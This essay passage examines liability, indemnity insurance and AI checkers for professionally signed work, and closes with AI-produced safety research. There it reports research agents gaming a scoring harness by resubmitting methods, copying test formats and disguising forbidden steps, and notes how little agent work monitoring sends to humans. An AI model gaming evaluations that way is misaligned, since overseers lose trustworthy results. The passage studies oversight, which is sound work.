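If the expert pays for any harm, she bears the full cost of mistakes, so she checks exactly as much as society would want. But the AI firm then has no reason to improve its system, since customers can't observe the improvement and won't pay more for it. If the AI firm pays, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may follow the system's answers too readily.

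The paper's main result is that making the expert liable can be the better rule only when it leads her to check and the check is worth its cost. Once the AI's starting accuracy is high enough, making the AI firm liable is always better. The better rule is the one that gives the expert and the AI firm higher combined profits, which equal social welfare in this model because whoever is liable compensates the victims in full.

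In the paper's numerical illustration, V is 4, H is 20, d is 4, and conditions are bad 30% of the time. Checking costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of unsound answers. By the paper's formulas, a liable expert checks when ρ starts between about 14% and 89%, and an expert who isn't liable never checks. Making the AI firm liable becomes the better rule when ρ starts at about 65%, where the AI is right around 82% of the time. When ρ starts between 65% and 89%, a liable expert would check, but society does better if the AI firm is liable and the expert doesn't check. Her clients would be well protected, but her signature would give them no additional reason to believe the work.

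De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the expert liable unless she checked. This rule leads to more checking than is worthwhile, some of it done only to make the AI firm pay instead. It also requires proof that she checked, and sometimes of what she found. A computer log like the one in Bock's case might not be enough.

De Chiara and colleagues assume in their model that both parties can pay in full, and they acknowledge that the best rule would change if one of them couldn't. An engineer who owns $1 million can't pay for a $20 million collapse, while a large AI firm probably can. That strengthens the case for making the AI firm pay at least the shortfall, as Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier suggested in 2005 for manufacturers whose customers harm other people.

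European law has moved partly in this direction. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes producers strictly liable for defects in products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers only death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A bank that lent too much because of a faulty valuation couldn't claim under it and would have to sue the surveyor.

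### How indemnity insurance works

Professional indemnity insurance, called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance in the US, covers professionals against claims that their mistakes or negligence caused someone a loss. An error doesn't trigger the policy until someone makes a claim. Most policies are "claims-made", which means the professional's insurer at the time of the claim pays, not the insurer when the work was signed. A retired engineer therefore has to keep buying cover for her old drawings.

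The claimant also has to allege that the professional did something wrong. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the London law firm Stewarts, points out that this could be difficult when an AI agent causes harm on its own. It should be easier when a professional signed the work, since the claimant can allege that the professional signed it without proper review.

The insurer pays up to a limit, often one per claim and another for the year. The policyholder pays the first part of each claim, called the deductible. This is one way to reduce moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout lists others: insurers can charge riskier customers more, monitor them, require precautions, or refuse to cover them.

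A firm that signs 5,000 reports a year, each with a 0.1% chance of leading to a $200,000 claim, should expect five claims a year, costing $1 million in total, or $200 per report. With a deductible of $20,000 per claim, the insurer expects to pay $900,000 of this and will charge somewhat more to cover its own costs and profit.

Suppose that a $100 review of each report would prevent 80% of the claims. Reviewing every report would cost $500,000 and prevent $800,000 of losses, so an uninsured firm that could pay its claims would do it. The insured firm would save only $80,000 in deductibles, so it will review the reports only if the insurer lowers the premium by at least $420,000. The insurer can afford to, because the reviews would save it $720,000.

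However, the insurer has to know that the firm does the reviews, or the firm could take the discount and skip them. The claims record is a slow way to find out. A smaller firm with 500 such reports a year would expect one claim every two years without reviews and one every ten years with them. Even if it reviewed nothing, it would have about a 37% chance of going two years without a claim. To find out sooner, an insurer could reread a sample of reports or plant errors in them, which costs money but gives it the detection rate that clients lack.

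Engineers' insurers seem to agree that review is what matters. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), published by the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of an American association of engineering firms, draws on interviews with 21 people, including insurance and legal specialists. They said liability comes from failing to review AI output properly, rather than from using AI. The report advises firms to record how engineers reached their decisions, and notes that firms may one day have to explain why they did not use an AI tool to help with review. A good record helps a firm defend against a claim, but it would make engineers' reports safer only if the engineers did the work it describes.

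Insurers don't always use their power well, either. Trout notes that critics have documented insurers charging too little to win customers and encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

### When the claims arrive together

The expected loss of $1 million a year would be a good guide if the firm's mistakes were unrelated. But suppose the firm drafts all its reports with one AI model, which is normally faultless. In one year out of a hundred, an update introduces a fault that leads to claims on 10% of the reports. The average loss is still $1 million a year, but the firm's experience would be very different:

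| | Unrelated errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Claims in a typical year | About 5 | 0 |
| Claims in the worst year of a hundred | About 11 | 500 |
| Cost in that year | $2.2 million | $100 million |

If the firm's policy pays at most $2 million a year, it covers nearly all of the losses from unrelated errors but only 2% of the losses in the year of the shared fault. The firm's owners would probably go bankrupt, and most of the 500 clients would get little or nothing. Yet the firm has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, after which the firm, its clients and its insurer might all think the reports were extremely reliable.

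Some policies would pay even less, because they treat related claims as one claim. In AIG Europe v Woodman, more than 200 investors in two failed holiday developments claimed over £10 million from a firm of solicitors whose policy paid up to £3 million per claim. The UK Supreme Court held in 2017 that claims about the same development were related, but claims about different developments were not. Under that policy's wording, claims over hundreds of reports with the same fault might not count as related if the clients were unconnected, but other policies combine any claims that share a cause.

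An insurer normally deals with bad luck by covering many firms. If it covered 100 firms like this one and their errors were unrelated, it would expect 500 claims a year, and in 19 years out of 20 the number would be within about 9% of that. If all 100 firms used the same faulty model, the insurer would instead face 50,000 claims totaling $10 billion in one year and none in most other years. Adding more firms that use the same model would make the bad year worse.

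*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI failure with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that dependence on a few underlying models is the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI, because one supplier's failure can cause losses for many insurers at once. The insurer Chubb also warns customers, in its guide *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, that AI makes losses larger, more uncertain and more likely to occur together.

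The example is deliberately extreme. Firms use different models, update them at different times and check work in their own ways, so a real portfolio would contain both shared and unrelated faults. Once someone finds a shared fault, the firm can also search for the other affected reports, as with the clay soil, and warn its clients before any harm occurs. A policy that paid for this search could save the insurer a lot of money.

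### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Verisk described for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026):

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
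|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in cover for a firm's products and completed work |

All three apply to general liability insurance, which covers things like a visitor falling on a firm's stairs. American insurers already commonly exclude engineers' professional services from these policies, so the new forms probably make little difference to a claim over a miscalculated beam.

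In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion that matters more to professionals who sign off on work. It applies to directors' and officers', fiduciary liability, and errors and omissions insurance. It removes cover for claims that arise from using or developing AI, or from failing to identify content that someone else produced with AI. An engineer might therefore lose cover for a claim because a subcontractor used AI without telling her.

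It isn't clear how many policies contain these exclusions. In July 2026 a Verisk vice-president who had helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, and no leading court case had tested how judges would interpret them. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and E&O policies. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says that AIG and Chubb have the option to use the ISO forms. AIG explained that it adopts all the standard forms automatically, so having the option doesn't show that it plans to use them.

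More than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that the policy neither expressly covers nor excludes it, according to figures from the insurance broker Aon in the same report. Such a policy may well cover a claim over an AI-drafted report, since the client's complaint is that the engineer was negligent, but the parties may have to argue about coverage after the loss. Marsh, a rival broker, has told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere. Verisk argues that insurers may refuse to sell the policy at all if they can't exclude a risk they don't understand. Both companies have a commercial interest, but Verisk has a point, since an engineer with a narrower policy is still better insured than one with none.

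Regulators that make insurance compulsory can limit what the policies exclude. The SRA's minimum terms for solicitors in England and Wales list the exclusions insurers may use, so an insurer can't add one for AI unless the SRA allows it. The insurer also can't refuse to pay a client because the firm gave false answers when it applied for the policy. Clients of most other professionals rely on whatever cover the professional bought.

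A few companies sell insurance for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered a policy called aiSure since 2018, which covers AI systems whose performance declines, and it will now cover errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in April 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, followed in July with a combination of standards, audits and insurance. Doctronic's malpractice policy for its prescribing system is an early example of similar cover in medicine.

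These policies don't necessarily cover the mistakes a signer worries about. When Armilla launched its policy, the Financial Times reported that a single error would not trigger a payout. The AI system would have to perform worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, for instance by falling from 95% accuracy to 85%. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, as expected, someone still has to find those errors. Leung and colleagues also warn that their survey describes what insurers say publicly, not what they would pay in a particular case.

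Few claims have tested any of this. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) summarises a November report from the insurer Allianz Commercial, which was tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. Its examples were accidents that claimants blamed on AI safety systems in vehicles and lawsuits by shareholders who said executives had misled them about AI. Allianz thought such cases could easily cost insurers around $100 million, but AI was not yet among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. These claims are still in progress, and none of the examples involves a professional who signed AI-drafted work. Allianz believes the known losses are a small part of the total, because AI's role is often hard to identify and claims take time to appear. Allianz benefits if businesses worry, because it sells insurance, but claims do take time to appear for buildings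 and other work that can fail years after someone signs it.

### What a premium can tell a client

Insurance could in principle give a client some reason to trust a report, as well as compensation if it is wrong. If an insurer has tested a firm's reports and offers to cover them at a low premium, that is some evidence that they are sound, because the insurer has to pay the claims if it has underestimated the risk. An auditor who certifies a bad system may lose some reputation.

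Clients would have to see the premium to use this evidence. Those who ask about insurance usually receive a certificate with the insurer's name, the dates and the limits. They rarely learn the premium, and they may not learn about an AI exclusion. The certificate shows the same $2 million limit whether the firm reviews every report or none.

Even a visible premium would be hard to interpret, because it reflects the expected cost of claims rather than the number of errors. If 0.1% of a firm's reports are wrong and every error leads to a $200,000 claim, the expected cost is $200 per report. A second firm with ten times the error rate has the same expected cost if only a tenth of its errors lead to a claim of that size, so its insurer has no reason to charge more. The client would need to know what the insurer tested and what error rate it found. AI insurers often run simulations before they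 offer a policy, so they may have such figures. A firm could publish them alongside its premium, and would presumably want to if they were good.

French construction shows that insurance can lead to inspection as well as compensation. Since 1978, French law has made builders, architects and engineers liable for serious defects for ten years, without proof of negligence, and has required them to insure. The building's owner must buy a separate policy, whose insurer pays for repairs first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. Insurers often ask for an independent technical inspector to review the design, and the law requires one for some buildings. But each inspection takes time, so this arrangement faces the same shortage of reviewers if AI multiplies the number of designs.

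For a bank that lends on 5,000 valuations, insurance may be a good substitute for personal vouching. The bank may reasonably prefer a solvent insurer to a surveyor who read every page but can't pay a claim. It would still want to know how the insurer would cope if all the valuations were wrong at once.

The flood-wall report from the earlier example is a much harder case. If people drown, compensation is a poor substitute for a sound wall. If the wall is higher than it needs to be, the town may waste $5 million, a few hundred dollars per household, and never find out. Nobody will make a claim, so the insurer has no financial reason to look for that mistake. The insurer would also be partly guessing at the price of covering a wall that is too low, because a serious flood might come only once in a century. By then the engineer will have died and her last policy will have lapsed, but the families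 behind the wall will still depend on her flood levels being right.

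## Using AI to check what a person signs

The families behind the flood wall would be safer if someone found the mistake in the flood levels before the town built anything. An engineer with thousands of other reports to sign may not have time to look for it, but a second AI system can read the report in minutes. It could extend her review in several ways:

| Form of checking | What reaches the signer | What she still has to judge |
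|---|---|---|
| Flagging | The report, with doubtful passages marked | Whether each flag is right, and whether the unmarked passages are sound |
| Testing claims against sources | Each claim beside the passage that should support it | Whether the source is any good, and whether the system picked the claims that matter |
| Independent review | A separate review, finished before she starts | Which criticisms are serious, and what the review left out |
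| Comparing models | Several models' answers to the same question | Who is right when they differ, and how much their agreement means |

Flagging saves the most time. Suppose a checker reads all 80,000 of the engineer's calculations, of which 1% are wrong, and flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. She receives 720 correct flags and 3,960 false alarms. At ten minutes each, she can review them in 780 hours, about half her working year. But 85% of the flags are false, so she may learn to dismiss them quickly, and she gets no warning about the 80 wrong calculations that the checker missed.

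AI systems test claims much more accurately when they can see the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) scored AI judges by balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on sound and on flawed claims, so guessing scores 50%. The best judge without the source document scored 58.7%, while the worst judge with it scored 77.5%.

Giving an AI system access to the sources may not be enough to catch citation errors. In a trial reported in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose coding agent could download the papers that a manuscript cited but never did. The team's own system, Skepthical, always retrieves the cited papers for the claims it checks. It still missed many citation errors, mainly because it had not selected the claims for checking. A signer therefore needs to see which claims the system skipped as well as which ones it confirmed.

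An independent review is probably most useful if the engineer reads the report before she opens the AI's comments. Otherwise she may check only the parts they mention. But reading the report first takes more of her time, which was already short.

A professional who compares answers from several models may not be getting independent opinions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

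### What a second checker adds

Suppose an AI checker catches 90% of errors and the engineer catches 50%. If their misses are independent, she catches half of the 10% that the checker misses, and 5% of errors escape. If she misses everything the checker misses, 10% escape and she adds nothing, even though she still catches half of all errors. Her value therefore depends on how many of the checker's misses she catches, which her overall detection rate doesn't measure.

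Two AI checkers can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers that more than 350 models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

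More recent models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well AI judges could pick the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, two judges would both be wrong on about 0.6% of the comparisons. They were both wrong on roughly 5%, or 7.7 times as often. A second judge would therefore have caught fewer than half of the first one's mistakes, while an independent judge would have caught more than nine in ten.

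Hossain and colleagues also estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The main panel had ten judges built from five smaller models. Its r was 0.206, so it carried as much statistical information as about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would carry less information than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reported a similar result, with a nine-judge panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

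Choosing less similar judges helps, but the judges also have to be accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of three leading models.

### Checkers related to the drafter

There is particular reason to doubt an AI checker from the same family as the model that wrote the draft. In Kim and colleagues' data, AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Each judge compared a model's answer with its own, so it marked a wrong answer as right whenever both had made the same mistake. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. A checker from another family was often more useful, and this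 advantage tended to grow as models became stronger.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 AI-written pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written them together found 64 of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from another company, found 85. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could have been chance, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its records for the same-model reviews can't be verified.

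Song's figures also show how related errors can mislead a firm that estimates how many errors its reviewers missed. One common method uses the overlap between two reviewers' lists. If one reviewer finds 90 errors, another finds 50, and 45 are on both lists, the estimated total is 90 × 50 / 45 = 100. The reviewers have found 95 between them, so about five should remain. In Song's test, single reviews by the two models found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common. The same method gives a total of about 102, which would leave 17 unfound. There were actually 150 errors, and both models had missed 65 of them. The method gives too low a total when the same errors are hard for both reviewers to find, as they often will be.

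Models don't always make the same mistakes, though. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models judge whether AI agents had met the requirements of research and coding tasks. The cases they got wrong overlapped by only 16% to 21%, partly because one judged coding too strictly and the other two too leniently. Zubeldia and colleagues found almost no relation between which citation and numerical errors one of their best systems caught and which another caught. This may simply be because a long document gives two reviewers more places to look than a choice between two answers does. A firm would have to measure the overlap on its own work.

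### AI reviewers in the field

The largest field trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference that received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. An AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review in less than a day, at a cost of less than $1 per paper (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Each AI review was clearly labelled, contained no score or recommendation, and appeared beside at least two human reviews.

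Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 survey responses. On average, they rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but thought the AI reviews dwelt more on minor issues. Among reviewers and the senior members who oversaw them, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper.

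These answers suggest that people and AI miss different things, but they are opinions from people who chose to respond. Every paper received an AI review, so there is no comparison group for judging whether the AI reviews improved the conference's decisions.

Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. A model given a single instruction to review the paper caught 43% of them, and the full system, which worked in separate stages, caught 64%. The stage that assessed a paper's significance caught 53% of the errors in that category, but only 45% appeared in the final reviews. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes the same problem in a system built on a small model. That system caught 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, and it left some errors recorded in its log out of its review. A signer should therefore be able to see the log.

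Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They gave three leading models either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or detailed instructions of nearly 6,000 words:

| Share of planted errors caught | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed |
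|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |

Skepthical caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. Most systems raised few false alarms on the original papers, but their objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. When the leading systems' mathematical objections were pooled, the adjudicators judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The adjudicators were mostly AI systems, and a person checked their decisions about detected errors for only one paper.

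None of these systems reached the 90% in the earlier example. If a checker catches 70% of errors and a signer catches 30%, then 21% of errors get past both when their misses are independent, and 30% do when the signer misses everything the checker misses.

### Whether people catch more or defer

Most drafts that a good checker passes are sound, which gives the engineer even less reason to keep looking for errors. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the checker removes 90% of those, about 1.1% of the drafts that pass are wrong. If the checker's approval makes her less careful, so that she catches 20% of the errors it misses instead of 50%, then 8% of all errors escape instead of 5%.

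*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing cases that a party may win because the other side never responded, as happened in most of the Hanna firm's debt suits. People with the assistant generally did better than either people or the assistant alone. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right.

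*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It covers 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where a person's help should have been most valuable. Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been chance, and people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

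A firm could try to prevent this by showing the signer evidence instead of a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people judging whether statements were factual. Seeing the AI's full output made them rely on it too much. Seeing only its search results didn't help them when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong, perhaps because they ignored the results.

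The difference between these trials may come from how easily people could check the AI's answer. A reviewer can look in a court file for a required document, but someone who can't answer a hard question may have no way to tell whether the AI's answer is right. If that explains the difference, AI help is safest when each finding comes with something the signer can quickly confirm, such as the drawing that shows the correct span. For peer review, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls for user studies of whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on.

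### Who checks the checker

Naito objects that an AI checker makes mistakes too, so someone has to verify its verdicts. If another AI system does that, someone has to verify that system, and the chain ends with a human reviewer, whose time was already scarce. *Pramana* (2026) argues that measuring an AI judge's accuracy requires knowing the right answers, and that improving those answers takes either the work the judge was supposed to do or a stronger judge, whose accuracy is also unknown.

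A firm could measure how reliable its checker is without verifying every verdict. A hospital laboratory does this when it tests its equipment on samples with known values instead of repeating each blood test by hand. The firm could similarly plant 300 errors in its calculations and count how many the checker finds. If it finds 270, its detection rate is 90%, give or take about 3.4 percentage points. Preparing each error might take an engineer two hours, or 600 hours in all, which is 27 seconds for each of 80,000 calculations. This approach is consistent with Naito's argument, because he objects specifically to relying on an "unverified verifier" and recommends periodic audits with known errors.

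The same test can show whether the engineer catches errors that the checker misses. The firm can mix the 30 errors that the checker missed into her ordinary work. If she finds about half of them, she and the checker together miss about half as many errors as the checker alone. If she finds none, the firm can be 95% confident that she catches fewer than 10% of errors of this kind, and it should change what it asks her to do.

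But a firm has to validate a checker separately for each kind of work. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the planted citation errors in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is partly because models know the machine-learning literature better. A firm that tested the checker only on machine-learning papers would have overestimated its catch rate for citation errors in astrophysics by a factor of about three. An engineering firm could make the same mistake by testing its checker on houses and then using it on bridges.

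A change of model or instructions can matter just as much. For astrophysics papers, replacing GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro under the short request would have cut detection from 61% to 12%. A firm that keeps its planted errors can repeat the test cheaply after a model update. Of the systems for which Zubeldia and colleagues give costs, Skepthical was the most expensive at $2.41 per paper, or about $720 for 300 papers. New kinds of work are more expensive to test because they need new errors. AI can help create these, as in *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to create 713 pairs of papers and errors. But a firm should keep its own set private, since a model might learn the answers from a published one.

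As in tests of human reviewers, planted errors may not resemble real ones, and mistakes reused from past work will include few of the kind that nobody notices.

The test result can also mislead when the drafter uses the same checker. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, and the drafting system runs the checker and corrects the 90% of errors it finds. The 1% of drafts that are still wrong when they reach the engineer contain the errors the checker missed. If she runs it again, it may find a few of them, because a model doesn't find the same errors every time, but it won't find 90%. She should test her checker on drafts that have already been through the drafter's own checks.

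### What the signature attests to

An engineer who has done all this could honestly sign a statement like this: "Version 4 of our checker passed this calculation. In March it found 270 of 300 errors planted in beam calculations. I resolved its two queries and compared the span and loads with the client's instructions myself."

The first part reports the checker's measured performance. Unlike a clean sample of other calculations, the checker's verdict is evidence about this beam. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the checker passes every sound draft, a pass raises the odds that this one is right from 9:1 to about 90:1, whether or not anyone signs. The engineer's signature adds her word that the test covered this kind of work, that the checker was run on the final version, and that she had good reasons for dismissing any flags.

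The last part of the statement covers what the engineer examined herself, and she can choose what the checker is least able to assess. A checker that is given only the drawings can't account for the shelves of files the client mentioned in the office example, even if its arithmetic is perfect. If it saves her an hour of recalculating beams, she might do best to spend that hour asking the client what each room is for.

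## Signing off AI-produced safety research

AI safety researchers study whether AI systems deceive people, help criminals or act against their instructions. Governments and the public rely on their findings as a town relies on an engineer's flood levels. AI systems do a growing share of this research, so the people who sign it vouch for more work and have done less of it themselves.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area where Claude works without human involvement. The 26% figure covers all of the company's AI research, so it doesn't show how much of the safety research Claude leads.

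Claude also produced the ratings behind the 26% figure. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how staff had carried them out, and separate Claude models judged how much of the work was automated. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Someone at Anthropic could easily vouch for this procedure, but to vouch for the figure they would need to know how often the ratings are right.

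Anthropic's monitoring sends very little of its agents' work to human reviewers. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used platform. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work a week, or one to two in every thousand, and sent about 50 to people. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so the system sent people at most about one in a million. Staff who supervise agents also see some of their work directly. The 50 transcripts were those the system ranked as most urgent, so reading them reveals little about what it missed.

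### Research with a score and research without one

Safety research is easiest to hand over to AI when a test can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller AI models. The behaviours included deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

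Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before it had any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests. For each test, the score was

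(trained model's result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

A model that was honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards has closed half the gap to 100%, so it scores 50%. The program combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root, so a method that scored 50% on two tests and 0% on a third would get 0% overall. An ordinary average would give it 33%. The geometric mean stopped agents from winning by improving on only some of the tests.

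For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 human researchers for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had up to eight hours each but couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

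The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could rerun. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, checked the code before each run. Afterwards, another monitor scanned the agents' records, and Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious case. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it had copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden step. The paper reports none of the 39 as a winner. The monitor may have missed some cheating. If it caught half, there were about 78 cases. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

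The paper's main claims concern only the winning methods, so anyone signing it doesn't need to vouch for all 1,601. Retraining ten winners would take about five hours of processor time, and a person could read the code for each. Rerunning them matters because each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best score is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the selected methods on a behavioural audit that wasn't used to select them.

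Many research questions don't come with a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. One paper, co-written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examined the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was working from. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

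The agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They were much worse at deciding what the experiments showed. One agent tested a few possible signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

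AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections, mixed in with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. A signer who only checked whether each sentence was accurate might therefore have approved much of these papers, even though the papers didn't answer the question. The signer also had to judge whether the experiments were worth running, which is hard without knowing the subject well.

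Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already chosen their own approaches to the questions, knew that AI had written them. But both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't be the reason these agents failed where the others succeeded. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people had chosen the problems and built reliable tests before the agents began. Kirgis and colleagues had to find experts who could spend days reviewing each paper, so they studied only two.

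### How mathematicians checked AI proofs

Mathematics should be the easiest kind of research to vouch for, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, which were produced largely by an unreleased model and covered 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

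OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, which is a suitably narrow attestation. The company had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to release the work, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out that the panel did not endorse the findings. Readers could easily mistake the consultation for an endorsement.

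OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but they reflect only the problems already found. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about the proofs that Lean had not checked.

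The checked proofs could help readers judge the others if OpenAI said how often trying to write a proof in Lean had exposed a mistake. The checked proofs still wouldn't be a random sample, since the easier ones may have been written in Lean first. Experts can't necessarily judge the rest by reading them, either. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

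Even a valid Lean proof may not support the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof did not match the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but a signed statement that a computer had checked the paper would have been false.

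OpenAI has withheld a 1,147-page proof for another famous problem while a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, decides what to do. The committee's approval would then mean something, but until the proof is released, nobody else can look for mistakes.

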